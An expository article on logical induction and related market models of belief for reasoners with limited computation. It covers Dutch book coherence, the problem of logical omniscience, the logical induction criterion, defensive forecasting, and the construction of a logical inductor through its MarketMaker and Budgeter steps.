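# Logical induction and other market models of belief under limited computation

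## Why does standard probability fail a reasoner with limited computing time?

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of reasonable belief for a reasoner that lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the reasoner's degrees of belief as prices in a market and count the prices as reasonable if no trader with limited computing power can profit from them without limit. The theory is the best-known of several market models of belief meant to fill a gap in ordinary probability theory.

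The reasoner's beliefs are about sentences, which are statements in a formal language precise enough for a computer to manipulate, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" or "this program outputs 0 when given the number 7". A theory is a set of sentences taken as axioms. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows by a fixed rule from earlier steps, and a theorem is a sentence that has a proof. A computer can check a proof mechanically, but finding one can take arbitrarily long.

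### Two kinds of uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but doesn't know what it will output. This may be because the input depends on a coin toss that the observer didn't see. Thinking can't remove this kind of uncertainty, called empirical uncertainty; somebody has to look at the coin. Or the observer may not have worked out what the program does, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, and the observer can reduce it by thinking alone because they already have all the information they need.

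Most real uncertainty mixes the two, but logical uncertainty on its own is also common, and people handle it with numbers that look much like ordinary probabilities. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, which nobody has the computing resources to find. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten, although the digit is not random. Yuan's other example is a very large number N, picked with no special structure. Before any test for divisors, a sensible probability that N is prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, because that is roughly how common primes are among numbers of that size. For a number near 10<sup>100</sup>, this is about 1 in 230. Someone who then notices that the last digit is odd should double the probability to about 1 in 115. The estimate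 improves because the person has thought more about N, whose digits were all available from the start.

Some probabilities for logical facts seem better than others, but standard probability theory permits only 0 and 1.

### The Dutch book argument

The case for the standard theory rests largely on a betting argument by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The argument treats the price a reasoner considers fair for the share as the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Someone who is 60% confident of A, for example, prices a share in A at 60 cents.

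In de Finetti's version, as Flaminio, Godo and Hosni describe it in *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, a bookmaker publishes a price for each event and must accept any number of bets at those prices. The gambler chooses how much to stake and which side to take, so the bookmaker may end up as buyer or seller. This gives the bookmaker a reason to set fair prices, because gamblers will sell if a price is too high and buy if it is too low.

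Suppose a reasoner prices a share in A and a share in not-A at 60 cents each. A trader sells the reasoner one of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. If the prices were 40 cents each, the trader would instead buy both shares for 80 cents and collect $1. Only prices that add up to $1 rule out both trades.

An arbitrage is a set of trades that makes a profit whatever the truth turns out to be. To the agent who loses, the same trades are a Dutch book, which the philosopher Hajek defines as a set of bets, bought or sold at the agent's own prices, that guarantees a net loss.

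A world is one way things could be, and each share has a definite value in each world. De Finetti proved that a set of prices is safe from every Dutch book exactly when it is a weighted average of the worlds' share values, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. If the only shares are in A and not-A, there are two worlds, with share values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Putting weight p on the first gives the prices (p, 1 − p). The prices (0.6, 0.6) don't have that form, so someone can make a Dutch book against them. The weights form a probability distribution over the worlds, and prices that agree with such a distribution are called coherent.

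Coherent prices obey the probability axioms given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*: every probability lies between 0 and 1, a tautology has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Philosophers disagree about how much a betting loss can prove about belief, but a second argument reaches the same conclusion without bets. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, presents both arguments and credits the second to James Joyce. It scores beliefs by their distance from the truth, measured here by squared error. The pair (0.6, 0.6) misses by 0.4 on the true sentence and by 0.6 on the false one, for a total of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The pair (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. It is closer to the truth whether or not A is true, so the reasoner had no good grounds for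 holding the first pair.

### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

Both arguments depend on the list of worlds. The standard list contains only logically possible worlds, and that choice makes the theory unusable for a limited reasoner.

Let φ be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so "1+1=2" implies φ. A coherent reasoner never gives a sentence a higher probability than anything that sentence implies. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that such a reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2.

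A reasoner has not computed the digit, so it prices "1+1=2" at $1 and φ at 10 cents. If φ is true, a trader can sell the reasoner a share of "1+1=2" and buy a share of φ, which leaves the trader with 90 cents. The trader then owes $1 on the first share and collects $1 on the second, and so keeps the 90 cents. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to not-φ, and the only coherent price for φ is zero. A price of 10 cents is therefore incoherent either way, though nearly any sensible person would have named it.

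The same problem arises for computations other than the digits of π. Yuan defines coherence for a whole formal language by three conditions: a trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". If a coherent reasoner gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability 1, it must give every theorem probability 1 too, because given the axioms each theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth. Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that finishes, including each digit of π, so the reasoner must be certain of these outputs even before computing them. It can still be unsure about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

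This requirement, called logical omniscience, is that a reasoner know everything that follows from what it already accepts. It causes no trouble in the problems to which statisticians first applied the theory. As Pettigrew points out, someone estimating a coin's bias from twenty tosses can easily see all the relevant logical relations. The requirement is much less plausible for a first-year logic student who encounters the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, known as Peirce's law, and tests it with a truth table. The formula is true in all four rows. Pettigrew finds nothing irrational in a student who starts out unsure and becomes more confident with each row, but the standard theory requires the student to be certain before starting the table.

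The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, raised the problem in a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. He considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but couldn't show it.

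### Coherence for the implications one has noticed

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. Both proposals hold reasoners only to the logical relations they have noticed. If A implies B, A's probability may exceed B's only until the reasoner has proved the implication.

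Pettigrew works out Hacking's version in detail. He keeps the betting argument but expands the list of worlds to include every world that the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out by observation or thought, even though some of them are logically impossible. He allows these worlds because he thinks the standard list faults people for losses that they could foresee only after reasoning they haven't done. He considers this a milder version of the mistake of calling a choice irrational whenever another choice would have turned out better, which confuses being rational with being right.

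For example, suppose someone has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the person hasn't looked at its structure, so they haven't ruled out any of the eight ways to assign true and false to the three sentences. Say the person prices A at 30 cents and B at 40 cents.

| What the person has noticed | Worlds left | Allowed prices for C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | anything from 0 to $1 |
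| C is "A or B" | 4 | 40 to 70 cents |
| Also, A and B can't both be true | 3 | exactly 70 cents |

As the person learns more logic, the constraint tightens, until they know all the relevant logic and it matches the standard one. This is an attractive picture of mathematical learning. Sinan Dogramaci worries that such a rule is empty, since for any logical truth there could be someone who hasn't ruled out its falsehood. Pettigrew answers that this shows only that there is no single logical truth that everyone is rationally required to be certain of. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it fails, so it would be irrational for that teacher to doubt it. Pettigrew's answer seems right, though limited.

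The first row of the table is harder to defend. Before the person notices anything, the rule allows any price for C, even zero, although C follows from a sentence priced at 40 cents. Similarly, someone who hasn't computed the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π hasn't ruled out any of its ten possible values, so the rule allows them to be 99% sure that it is a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of such a person's reasoning, and most readers will agree. The weakened rule governs what to believe once there is a proof, but most of the interesting work of mathematical judgment happens earlier, when people suspect a relationship that nobody has proved.

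Other repairs leave the same question open. The *Bounded Rationality* entry describes a later proposal by Good, from 1983, in which the reasoner imagines an accomplice who knows the mathematical fact and holds back part of the information. The reasoner can coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows. But this replaces uncertainty about the digit with uncertainty about the accomplice, and it doesn't determine which probabilities to hold. Another approach keeps full coherence as the ideal and measures how far a reasoner falls short of it. By that measure, a 10-cent price on a true sentence about π is still a defect, and a reasoner with no time to compute the digit can do nothing about it.

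### Limiting the trader

Hacking's approach changes the list of worlds but not the trader, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues limit the trader. The trade that earned 90 cents from φ and "1+1=2" is a sure gain only for a trader who knows the digit, and who has therefore done a computation that the reasoner has not. Garrabrant and colleagues propose forbidding only the gains that a trader with limited computing power could find, so that a reasoner is no longer faulted because someone with unlimited computing power could beat it.

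"Logical Induction" makes "limited" precise using polynomial time, a standard notion from computer science. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. For an input of size 60, a procedure whose steps grow as the cube of the input size takes 216,000 steps, while one whose steps double with each extra unit of input takes more than a billion billion. Computer scientists conventionally call polynomial-time procedures efficient. Roughly, a trader is efficient if a polynomial-time procedure can write down its trading strategy.

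The proposal also changes the period over which profits count. A classical Dutch book is a single package of bets with a guaranteed profit, whereas here the trader may keep trading forever and the running total counts. In Yuan's informal statement, an efficient bookie must not be able to make arbitrarily large amounts of money without also taking arbitrarily large risks.

Because it covers a longer period, the criterion catches errors that Hacking's rule misses. Suppose a reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 90 cents for each of a thousand digits that it hasn't computed. It hasn't ruled out that all of them are 7s, so there is no Dutch book in Hacking's sense. But a trader who sells one share on each digit collects $900. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, as in the parts of π that people have computed, the trader pays out about $100 and makes about $800. The strategy takes almost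 no computation, and the trader can repeat it on each following thousand digits. To stop the losses, the reasoner has to lower its prices towards 10 cents. A trader can then profit in the long run only by predicting the digits better than chance, and no known efficient method does that for digits far enough out.

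## What is a logical inductor?

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement the logical induction criterion. To state it exactly, they define markets, deductive processes, plausible worlds, traders and exploitation.

The definitions use the language of trading, but checking a market against the criterion involves no actual trades. The prices are a fixed list, and the traders are hypothetical tests of that list. A trader can buy even a million shares at the listed price, whereas in a real market such a large purchase would push the price up.

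### The market and the deductive process

A market in this sense is a computable sequence of price lists P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub>, …, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of the language a price, a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 0.75 means a share in φ costs 75 cents on day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner recording its beliefs in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. They want the beliefs written out in full to separate what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum of ones to tell whether it is even.

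The deductive process is a program that outputs a finite set of proved sentences D<sub>n</sub> on each day n, and each set includes the previous day's. It might represent a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. This process releases every theorem eventually, but often very late. If the shortest proof that settles some digit of π is a billion characters long, the process doesn't settle that digit until day one billion. A good reasoner should have sensible prices for sentences about the digit long before then.

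The definition does not include axioms or rules of proof. To connect a deductive process to a particular theory, Garrabrant and colleagues add the condition that the process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory. A logical inductor over such a process is called a logical inductor over the theory.

### Plausible worlds

The value of a share depends on whether its sentence is true, which may still be unknown on day n. The definition therefore values shares separately in each of many worlds. A world is any assignment of true or false to every sentence in the language. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true and respects "and", "or" and "not". For example, it must make "A and B" true exactly when it makes both A and B true.

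Let A be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8". No plausible world makes both A and not-A true. But early on, some plausible worlds make both A and B true, because ruling that out requires facts about numbers as well as the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Those worlds stop being plausible when the deductive process releases "A and B are not both true", or other sentences that imply it by those rules.

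This loose standard is practical because a program can always check a finite group of sentences against D<sub>n</sub> with a truth table, while no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with Peano arithmetic. The plausible worlds resemble Hacking's enlarged list of worlds, except that proofs released by a program take the place of relations a person has noticed.

### Traders

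Suppose a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two shares of ψ. The trader pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, a net payment of 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues write this transaction as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Its value in a given world is the result of replacing each sentence with 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. The transaction is worth $2.40 if φ is true and ψ is false, and −$2.60 if φ is false and ψ is true. In the second case, the trader has spent 60 cents and owes $1 on each share of ψ it sold.

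A trading strategy for day n has the same form, but the numbers of shares can depend on the prices:

T<sub>n</sub> = ξ<sub>1</sub>(φ<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) + … + ξ<sub>k</sub>(φ<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the price of φ<sub>i</sub> on day n, and (φ<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) represents buying one share at that price. The coefficient ξ<sub>i</sub> is a formula that can use any price from day 1 to day n. Its value is the number of shares to buy, or to sell if it is negative. If each sentence is valued at its price, every (φ<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) is zero, so the reasoner considers every trade fair.

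The formulas can contain prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a restricted form of division. All of these are continuous, so a tiny change in prices produces only a tiny change in the order. The proof that unexploitable prices exist depends on this continuity.

One of the paper's example strategies compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ is priced at 40 cents and "not not φ" at 60, it buys a fifth of a share of φ for 8 cents and sells a fifth of a share of "not not φ" for 12 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 4 cents. The strategy works without any information about what φ means.

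A trader is a sequence of strategies T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>, ..., one for each day. The trader is efficient if some program, given the number n, writes out T<sub>n</sub> in a number of steps at most polynomial in n, so the program is allowed more time on later days. The forum glossary *logical inductor notation and definitions* points out that this limit applies only to writing the strategy down. The program writes formulas that respond to the prices, without receiving the prices itself.

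The program doesn't receive the list of proved sentences either. A trader whose trades depend on whether the deductive process has released φ must run the process itself, within its own time limit. Some of the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs do this, and they may not detect that a sentence is settled until long after the process has settled it.

### Exploitation

Adding up a trader's strategies from day 1 to day n, with the actual prices filled in, gives its total holdings of cash and shares. For a world W, the expression W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) is the value of those holdings in W. The trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if the set of values

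{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n is any day and W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below and not bounded above. In other words, there is some fixed amount that the trader's losses never exceed, on any day and in any world plausible on that day, but there is no such amount for its gains.

In the paper's first example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share each day. Suppose the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on day 10. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader's shares are worthless.

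| Day | Total spent | Lowest plausible value of holdings | Highest plausible value of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The trader is never down by more than $4.50, and from day 10 it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. It would do so whatever the date of the proof, because if the process released the sentence on day t, the trader's greatest loss would be (t − 1)/2 dollars, which is finite for any t.

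The market fails because it never corrects the price. If it had raised "1+1=2" to $1 on day 1,000 and kept it there, the trader's gain would have stopped at $499.50, and this trader would not have exploited the market. Because the criterion applies to the whole sequence of prices, a logical inductor can have bad prices for a long time, and on any particular day someone may be able to make a Dutch book against it.

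### Why cash payments are the wrong measure

The "1+1=2" example also works if the reasoner pays $1 on each share when the deductive process releases its sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues use this payout rule to introduce exploitation, but then give an example where it fails.

Let φ and ψ be two sentences such that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents. It has spent $5, so its holdings are −5 + 10φ + 10ψ.

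| World | Value before the release of "φ or ψ" | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $15 | $15 |
| Only φ true | $5 | $5 |
| Only ψ true | $5 | $5 |
| Neither true | −$5 | no longer plausible |

Once the process has released "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, and the trader is at least $5 ahead. But the process never releases either φ or ψ on its own, so the shares never pay out and the trader stays down $5 in cash.

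Counting only cash gives the wrong result for these prices. One share of φ and one of ψ are together certain to be worth at least $1, but the reasoner sells the pair for 50 cents. If the prices never change, the trader can buy the same shares every day after the release and add at least $5 a day to the lowest plausible value of its holdings. The reasoner could keep those prices forever under a definition based on cash, but a definition based on plausible worlds counts them as a mistake. It therefore requires the reasoner to respect the logical relations between sentences that can never be proved or disproved.

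### Why losses need a limit, and gains don't have to be zero

Without the limit on losses, no market could meet the criterion. Suppose the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, so that on every day it is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. One trader buys a share of this undecidable sentence every day, and another sells one. If the price stays at 50 cents, then after n days the buyer is ahead by n/2 dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller is ahead by the same amount in the worlds where it is false. At any price, the buyer's daily gain in the first kind of world and the seller's in the second add up to exactly $1, so at least one of the two totals must grow without limit. The traders are betting more and more on opposite sides of an open question, and neither has found a mistake. The limit on losses excludes this kind of success, since at 50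 cents each trader can lose as much as it can win.

The criterion allows each trader a finite profit but sets no common limit on those profits. Forbidding profits altogether would bring back logical omniscience. For any theorem, there is an efficient trader that buys one share of it on day 1 and never trades again, and this trader profits unless the theorem already costs $1. To deny profits to all such traders, a reasoner would have to be certain of every theorem from the start. A fixed limit, such as $100, would have the same problem, because a trader could buy a thousand or a million shares instead of one.

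The definition measures a trader's losses in the worst plausible world and its gains in the best one, so a trader can count as exploiting a market because of gains in worlds that may not be the real one. The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that this makes the criterion too strong.

A trader can exploit a market that keeps the same prices every day if the language includes sentences b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on about which the theory implies nothing. There are 2<sup>m</sup> possible descriptions of how the first m of these sentences turn out, and exactly one is correct. The prices of these descriptions must add up to $1, since otherwise a trader could exploit the market by simple arbitrage, so at least one description costs no more than 1/2<sup>m</sup> dollars. The trader goes through all the descriptions, for larger and larger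 m. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for what it paid and spends the same $1 on the next description, so it never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches the cheapest description for m = 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 if that description is correct. The best case grows without limit as m grows, so the trader exploits the market.

So no unchanging set of prices is a logical inductor, not even the final prices that a logical inductor approaches over time. The post calls this extremely weird, since a reasoner that could skip straight to its own perfected beliefs would not meet the definition. It offers two ways to weaken the definition. The first would count a trader's gains only if the worlds where they occur have positive probability under a suitable measure. The second would count them only if they grow steadily towards infinity in some world,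 rather than just spiking occasionally. A reply to the post sketches an argument that the second change would still rule out every unchanging market.

The result matters little to a reasoner in practice, because no program can compute the final prices for a theory like Peano arithmetic, so the reasoner could not have skipped to them anyway. The result is still a fair criticism of the definition, because the worlds in which this trader grows rich can be too irregular for any program to describe.

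### Many markets meet the criterion

Many different price sequences satisfy the criterion. If someone replaced a logical inductor's first million price lists with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor.

The differences between logical inductors can also last forever. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process must be one too. The forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample. It starts with any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, which I'll call the slow market. For each day n, let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "on day n, the slow market prices this very sentence below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express this sentence because it can describe the program that computes the slow market's prices. In the slow market, the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the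 price repeatedly fell well below that, the sentences on those days would be true and underpriced, and if it repeatedly rose well above, they would be false and overpriced.

We can then build a sharp market that resists all efficient traders and also all traders with enough time to compute the slow market's prices. This market is also a logical inductor. A trader that can compute the slow market's prices can determine whether φ<sub>n</sub> is true, so the sharp market must price φ<sub>n</sub> near $1 when it is true and near zero when it is false. The average of the two markets' prices is therefore about 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. An efficient trader can buy when the average is near 75 cents, sell when it is near 25 cents, and wait for each sentence to be settled before trading again. It makes about 25 cents each time, so it exploits the average.

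Two reasoners can therefore both meet the criterion and still disagree by about 50 cents on the price of a new sentence every day. If they average their prices, the result does not meet the criterion.

### The choice of polynomial time

The sharp market resists a larger class of traders than the criterion requires, and a designer could also choose a smaller class. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit on traders would give "dumber" inductors that take less time to run. They chose polynomial time for convenience. For example, a polynomial-time procedure that uses another polynomial-time procedure as a step still runs in polynomial time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes the choice as not crucial to the definition.

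The forum post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders contains one for exponential-time traders. The second inductor consists of the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>. Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit this thinned-out market. On its nth day of trading it would need at most about 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps, for some fixed number c. A polynomial-time trader in the original market has far more time than that on day 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>. It could copy the exponential-time trader on the days kept, do nothing on the others, and so exploit the original market, which is impossible.

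### The existence theorem

These definitions don't guarantee that a logical inductor exists. There are infinitely many efficient traders, and their orders can depend on the same day's prices, so it isn't obvious that any computable market could prevent all of them from exploiting it. Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that for every deductive process, there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the logical induction criterion relative to it. In their construction, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day, so a reasoner could write out each day's beliefs in full. As a corollary, every theory whose axioms a program can list has a computable logical inductor.

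The theorem requires the market to be computable but not to be efficient, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of the market they construct as "abysmal". Computability is still a substantial requirement. They contrast their result with a probability distribution over sentences that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined in 2013. That distribution has many desirable properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate it.

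## How are prices found that no efficient trader can exploit?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their existence theorem by describing a program that computes suitable prices. Each day, the program combines the efficient traders into one trading strategy and then searches for prices at which that strategy can gain almost nothing.

### One sentence and two traders

Suppose there is only one sentence, with price p in dollars. The first trader orders 0.8 − p shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.3 − p shares. The program multiplies the first trader's orders by a weight of 1/2 and the second's by 1/4, which gives a combined order of

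½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.475 − 0.75p.

| Price | Combined order | Largest possible combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | buy 0.1 shares | 5 cents, if the sentence is true |
| 63.3 cents | nothing | nothing |
| 80 cents | sell 0.125 shares | 10 cents, if the sentence is false |

At 63.3 cents, the first trader buys a twelfth of a share and the second sells a twelfth. If the sentence is true, the first trader gains about 3 cents and the second loses the same amount. If it is false, the first loses about 5 cents and the second gains the same amount. The market loses nothing either way, and the program can set this price without knowing whether the sentence is true.

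Sometimes no price brings the combined order to zero. For example, a trader that orders 1.2 − p shares buys at every price up to $1. The program then sets the price at $1, where the trader buys 0.2 shares. A share is never worth more than $1, so the trader can't profit. Similarly, if the traders would sell at every price, the program sets the price at $0.

### Defensive forecasting

This method of setting prices predates logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes it as a game between three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S that gives the number of tickets Skeptic will buy at each possible forecast p. Forecaster then chooses p, and Reality announces an outcome y, which is 0 or 1. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p), just as a trader's does after buying S(p) shares at price p.

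Vovk and colleagues proved that Forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from growing, even if Reality chooses the outcomes to make the forecasts look bad. If S is zero somewhere, Forecaster announces a forecast where it is zero. Otherwise S is always positive or always negative, because it is continuous and can't change sign without passing through zero. Forecaster then announces 1 if S is positive and 0 if it is negative.

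A computer can find the zero by repeatedly halving an interval. Vovk and colleagues did this with a Skeptic that tests calibration, which means checking whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. On 1,000 random bits, their forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, their forecasts fell fairly quickly and then rose again, with a pause around one half.

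The paper *Predictions as statements and decisions* relates the method to an older lemma by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which turns any test of randomness into forecasts that pass it.

Researchers still use and extend defensive forecasting. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, call it powerful and underappreciated. They use it to derive simple, near-optimal algorithms for several standard problems, including calibration and combining expert advice. With 1,000 experts, for example, their forecaster's total squared error exceeds the best expert's by at most about 3.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

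They also warn that the forecasts are only as good as the test they are designed to pass. Suppose the test only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. A forecaster could then pass it on a basketball player's free throws by announcing 1 after every success and 0 after every miss. After 1,000 shots, the two averages would differ by at most 0.001, although the forecaster has learned almost nothing about the player. The logical induction program avoids this problem by testing its prices against every efficient trader.

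*Logical Induction* cites Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock's 2012 paper on learning in prediction markets as a close precedent for its use of prices. It doesn't cite defensive forecasting.

### Many sentences at once

Halving an interval works for one price, but a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the prices of others. For example, let A be "the 87,653rd digit of π is even", with price a, and let b be the price of not-A. One trader orders 0.8 − a shares of A and has no opinion about not-A. Another trader only knows that exactly one of the two sentences is true, so it orders 1 − a − b shares of each. If both have weight 1, the combined orders are

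- for A: 1.8 − 2a − b
- for not-A: 1 − a − b.

Both orders are zero only when a is 80 cents and b is 20 cents. The price b combines one trader's opinion about A with the other's knowledge of how the two sentences are related.

To show that suitable prices exist for any number of sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues define a price-adjustment map. It takes a list of prices and gives each sentence φ in the trading strategy a new price:

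new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + number of φ shares ordered)).

The map raises the price of a sentence the strategy buys and lowers the price of one it sells, but keeps every price between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the proof only requires the map to move each price in the right direction.

The possible price lists for k sentences form a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, the map is a continuous function from this cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every such function maps at least one point to itself. When k = 1, the function's graph is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal where the input and output prices are equal.

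At a fixed point, the map leaves every price unchanged. If the strategy buys some amount of φ there, the map tries to raise its price, so the price can only stay the same if it is already $1. If the strategy sells φ, the price must already be zero. A share bought for $1 can't be worth more than it cost, and a share sold for nothing can't be worth less than the seller received. For each sentence, therefore,

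(number of shares ordered) × (value of a share − price) ≤ 0.

Adding this up over all the sentences shows that the strategy makes no profit in any world. A world here is any assignment of true or false to the sentences, even one that makes A and not-A both true. The argument therefore works for sentences that nobody will ever settle, whereas in defensive forecasting the forecaster learns an outcome each round.

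This step also has a precedent. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extended the 2005 result to forecasts with many components, such as probabilities for several possible outcomes. They called the original result mathematically trivial, but needed the Schauder–Tikhonov fixed point theorem for the extension.

### MarketMaker

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and applying the map repeatedly may never reach it. Suppose a trader orders 3(0.5 − p) shares of a single sentence. The fixed point is 50 cents, but starting from 60 cents, the map gives 30 cents, 90 cents, zero and $1, then alternates between zero and $1 forever.

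The fixed point may also be irrational, but the definition of a market requires every price to be a rational number. For example, the order 0.5 − p<sup>2</sup> is zero only when p is the square root of one half, about 70.71 cents.

MarketMaker, the first of the program's three subroutines, deals with both problems by searching for approximate prices. It receives all earlier prices and a strategy for day n. It then goes through every list of fractional prices, one by one, until it finds one at which the strategy gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in every world. The strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, so MarketMaker can check every combination of true and false for them. The search always ends because the possible gain varies continuously with the prices, so fractions close enough to the fixed point must meet this limit. Sentences that the strategy doesn't mention get a price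 of zero.

For the order 0.5 − p<sup>2</sup>, a price of 70 cents is good enough on day 8. At that price the trader buys 0.01 shares and can gain at most 0.3 cents, which is below the limit of about 0.39 cents. On day 9 the limit halves, so MarketMaker has to find a price closer to the root.

The limits for all days add up to less than $1:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 2<sup>−n</sup> < 1.

If MarketMaker sets the prices every day against a single trader, that trader can never be more than $1 ahead in any world, so it doesn't exploit the market. MarketMaker has an advantage because it receives the trader's formula for each day before setting that day's prices. To defend against every efficient trader, the program has to combine infinitely many of them into one.

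### Budgeter

Adding the traders together would not work, because one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. If one trader makes a dollar every day and another loses a dollar every day, their sum makes nothing, although the first trader is exploiting the market. Giving the second trader a small fixed weight doesn't help if its losses grow fast enough.

The second subroutine, Budgeter, therefore limits each trader's losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, and adjusts the trader's orders as follows:

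1. If the trader's original orders had already lost b dollars or more in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels today's order.
2. Otherwise, if today's order could take the total loss past b dollars in some plausible world, Budgeter scales the whole order down until it can't.
3. If neither applies, Budgeter leaves the order unchanged.

Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and its holdings are worth −$3 in one plausible world, so it has $2 left there. If today's order would lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter halves the order. The original order would have taken the trader to −$7, past its limit of −$5, so Budgeter cancels all its orders from the next day onwards.

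Past gains increase the amount a trader can risk. If a trader with a $5 budget is $100 ahead in every plausible world, it can risk up to $105. Successful traders can therefore affect prices more over time, and traders that run out of money can't affect them.

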